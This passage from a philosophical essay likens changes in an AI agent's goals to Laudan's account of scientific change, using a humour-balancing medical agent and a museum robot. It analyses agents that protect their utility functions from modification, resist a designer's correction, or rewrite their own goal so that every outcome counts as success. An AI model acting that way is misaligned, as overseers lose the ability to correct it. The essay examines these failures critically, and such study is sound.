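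Pärnpuu's parallel is about translating concepts, so it concerns taxonomic incommensurability. Standards need a separate parallel, and Laudan's three levels offer a way to build one. The result is an analogy, not a finding about real systems. An agent's world model corresponds to theories, its ways of estimating value to methods, and its final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, to aims.

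Imagine that medieval physicians could have built an agent to look after patients. They believed that health depends on a balance of four fluids, or humours, in the body:

| Level in science | Part of the agent | In the medieval agent | Possible reason to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | World model | The body contains four humours | It predicts illnesses badly |
| Method | Way of estimating value | Judge the balance by pulse and urine | The estimates prove unreliable |
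| Aim | Final goal | Keep the humours in balance | The goal proves impossible, or conflicts with another |

The agent can revise its world model much as scientists revise theories. If a model that includes infections predicts the course of fevers better, the agent has a reason to adopt it. While the agent believes in humours, it can also revise its estimates, for example when it learns that beetroot changes the colour of urine.

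But Laudan's scientists could keep their aims while they changed their theories, whereas the medieval agent cannot, because its goal refers to humours and has no object once the agent gives up the theory. The holist picture, in which everything changes together, fits this agent better than it fits the chemists of the 1780s, who could still want to explain combustion after they stopped believing in phlogiston.

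How closely the levels are tied together depends on how the programmers wrote the goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes that programmers specify the relevant objects by description, and that the agent then match those descriptions to objects in the model it learns. A goal about patients who can walk, eat and breathe easily would still apply after the agent dropped the humours from its model. Such a description still assumes some things about the environment, but those assumptions may be much safer than a theory of disease.

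It also matters whether balance was the agent's final goal. If the physicians gave the agent the goal of health and told it that balance was the way to achieve it, the agent can treat "if you want healthy patients, balance their humours" as a false claim about means and ends. Laudan's normative naturalism handles such rules well, but it has less to offer an agent that wants balance for its own sake.

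### Which goals Laudan's criticisms reach

Laudan allowed two criticisms of an aim: that nobody can achieve it or recognise when it has been achieved, and that it conflicts with what its supporters accept in practice. Criticism is easiest to justify when the goal is impossible. Pärnpuu calls a goal "warrantless" if the agent learns that it had no foundation, as when a system is asked to find the sister of someone who has no sister. This goal can't be defended as an ideal that people approach but never reach, because nobody can come close to finding a sister who does not exist. The same defence fails for the goal of balancing the humours.

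An agent needs no rule to drop such a goal if it is certain that success is impossible, because every action then does equally well by the goal. If it has any doubt, it may keep pursuing the goal. Suppose the medieval agent thinks there is one chance in a million that its old model is right. By that model, bleeding a patient has a 70 per cent chance of restoring the balance and doing nothing has a 20 per cent chance. The agent gives no utility to anything that happens if the new model is right. Bleeding then has an expected utility of 0.7 millionths and doing nothing has 0.2 millionths. Without a competing goal, the agent will go on bleeding patients. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, a short encyclopedia entry, describes the continued use of old goals as the worst possible outcome of a crisis.

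A ban on hopeless aims would stop this agent. The ban on goals whose achievement nobody can recognise is less attractive. It would count the museum robot's goal as defective, because the robot cannot tell whether the original is on the wall. Yet the museum still wants the robot to care about the difference, not to accept any painting that looks the same through its camera. Scientists who cannot check whether a theory is true may settle for one that predicts well, but if an agent with a goal about the world settles for what it can check, it may abandon what its programmers wanted.

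Laudan's other criticism applies when an agent's goals conflict. An agent that aims to keep a patient's humours balanced and to keep the patient alive may learn that bleeding serves the first goal but endangers the second. It then has a reason to change something but, as with Newton's gravity, it can't determine what to change from coherence alone.

Many goals escape both criticisms. An agent that wants to burn as many books as possible has a clear, achievable and easily checked goal, and it may have no other goal that could conflict with it. Each map also gives the museum robot achievable and consistent goals. Laudan's further test, whether a new aim fits the exemplary work in a field, can't exclude such goals unless the programmers supply exemplary work, perhaps as a list of actions they consider clearly good.

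### Judging by present goals and by later ones

For artificial agents, there is an unusually strong case for judging a change of values by the values held before it. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, he imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against everything it now wants, so its present goals give it a strong reason to prevent the change.

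He allowed a few exceptions. For example, an agent might deter attackers by changing its utility function to value revenge, even when revenge harms it, and letting them see the change. Here too, the agent judges the change by its present goals, because it adopts the new value to protect what it already cares about.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a formal version of the argument. An agent will make only essentially harmless changes to itself if it foresees their effects and judges them by its present utility function. An agent that does not foresee the effects is indifferent between keeping its goal and changing it, and may damage itself by accident.

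They also describe an agent that judges by the goals it will have later. Their example plays chess and discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that every situation satisfies completely. Suppose it expects to win 60 of its next 100 games. If it makes the change, it will stop trying and win perhaps five. The change is a loss of 55 wins by its present goal, but an improvement from 60 to 100 by its later goal, which counts every game as a perfect success. The winners of a scientific revolution also judge by standards they acquired in winning, but scientists cannot just choose a standard that any theory would meet, because their instruments would still show where the theory's predictions failed.

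Judging by present goals avoids this trap, but it doesn't resolve an ontological crisis. Everitt and colleagues define utility over the history of an agent's actions and sensor readings. That history doesn't depend on the world model, so their theorem doesn't cover a goal whose objects have disappeared. The museum robot may aim to preserve its goal, but each map is meant to do that. The robot has to decide what its goal means in the new model before it can tell which map would change that goal.

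De Blanc suggested that programmers could make this decision before they switch the agent on, by listing the models it might adopt and translating the goal into all of them. This protects the agent only against changes its programmers foresaw, and a medieval physician, for example, could hardly have listed a model that included bacteria.

From the third standpoint, we judge the change from the old goal to the new one. The medieval agent could pass a version of MacIntyre's test if it explained why balancing the humours had once seemed a good goal. Its programmers wanted healthy patients, and they saw that patients with a normal pulse and clear urine were usually healthy. This explanation supports health as the new goal, but it relies on what the programmers wanted, and an agent whose only goal is balance has no reason to care about that.

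*Value systematization* gives a more general account of reasonable change, suggesting that agents may replace many values with fewer, simpler ones, as utilitarians do when they reduce many moral rules to the single aim of increasing welfare. The agents balance this simplicity against "conservatism", the preservation of their existing values and goals. Neither consideration has a fixed weight, so two agents that start with the same values could reach different ones through equally careful steps. Kuhn's point about conflicting criteria would apply to both agents.

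### Where the comparison fails

Changing goals differs from changing theories most in the role of prediction. Scientists who disagree about aims usually still give some weight to accurate prediction, so they would all count it against a theory if an eclipse came an hour later than predicted. *Value systematization* says that we revise beliefs by balancing simplicity against the available data, but revise values by balancing simplicity against the values we already have. An agent can discover that its goal is impossible or that its estimates are wrong, but if two achievable final goals conflict, there may be no observation that favours either. The argument that we can judge a long series of changes by a standard shared by its first and last stages is therefore weaker for goals than for theories, unless the agent keeps some part of its old goal throughout.

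A scientific community also contains people who disagree. Patton notes in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again* that Kuhn admitted the sceptics may never be persuaded. These sceptics can remember questions the majority has dropped and object if a change goes badly. A single agent that replaces its goal may have no part that still holds the old one. It may still divide its confidence among several world models, as de Blanc expected, but those models differ only about the facts, and the agent has one set of goals. Programmers could keep a copy of the earlier version for comparison, but it would have trouble judging plans that its successor made with concepts the copy lacks.

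Agents also have designers, who can judge the change by their own standards, whereas no one outside eighteenth-century chemistry had the authority to say what it was for. The museum's curator can say which painting she meant, and for her that answers the question, whether or not the robot accepts it.

Whether the robot accepts her correction depends on how it treats its goal. If it has adopted the wrong map and judges everything by the resulting utilities, it will resist. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of agent they recommend would resist its designers in this way if the designers had specified its first utility function badly. Armstrong (2015) writes in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that learns its values while working has many opportunities to influence what it learns.

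The robot might behave better if it treated the choice of map as an open question about what the curator meant. With no evidence for either map, it has a 50 per cent chance of displaying the original whatever it does, so its expected utility is 0.5. It can raise this to 1 if a reliable curator tells it which arrangement of atoms is the original, so its present goal gives it a reason to ask her. This works because the goal of displaying what she meant stays fixed while the robot's beliefs about what she meant change. It would not help if her own wishes changed.

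Recent research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, addresses that problem. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use mathematical models and simulations of populations in which people often use AI. They warn of "value lock-in" when alignment methods do not adapt as people's values change. An agent that perfectly preserved its first designers' goals would carry this risk.

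But following every change would be no better. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI system should take into account, from changes it might do better to ignore. For instance, someone may have thought harder about a case, or may simply have answered inconsistently. The article argues that designers have to understand what caused a change before they choose a technical response. Giving different weights to a person's answers may suit a considered change of mind, while methods that tolerate errors suit random variation. Choosing between these responses means judging how the person moved from one preference to another, which requires a view of which causes are good.

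The AI system may itself help change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gains their approval by shaping those preferences. Approval gained this way would be as weak as that of students who approve of a scientific revolution after learning its standards from the winners' textbooks. To check for this, someone would need to know what people wanted before they used the system and why they changed their minds.
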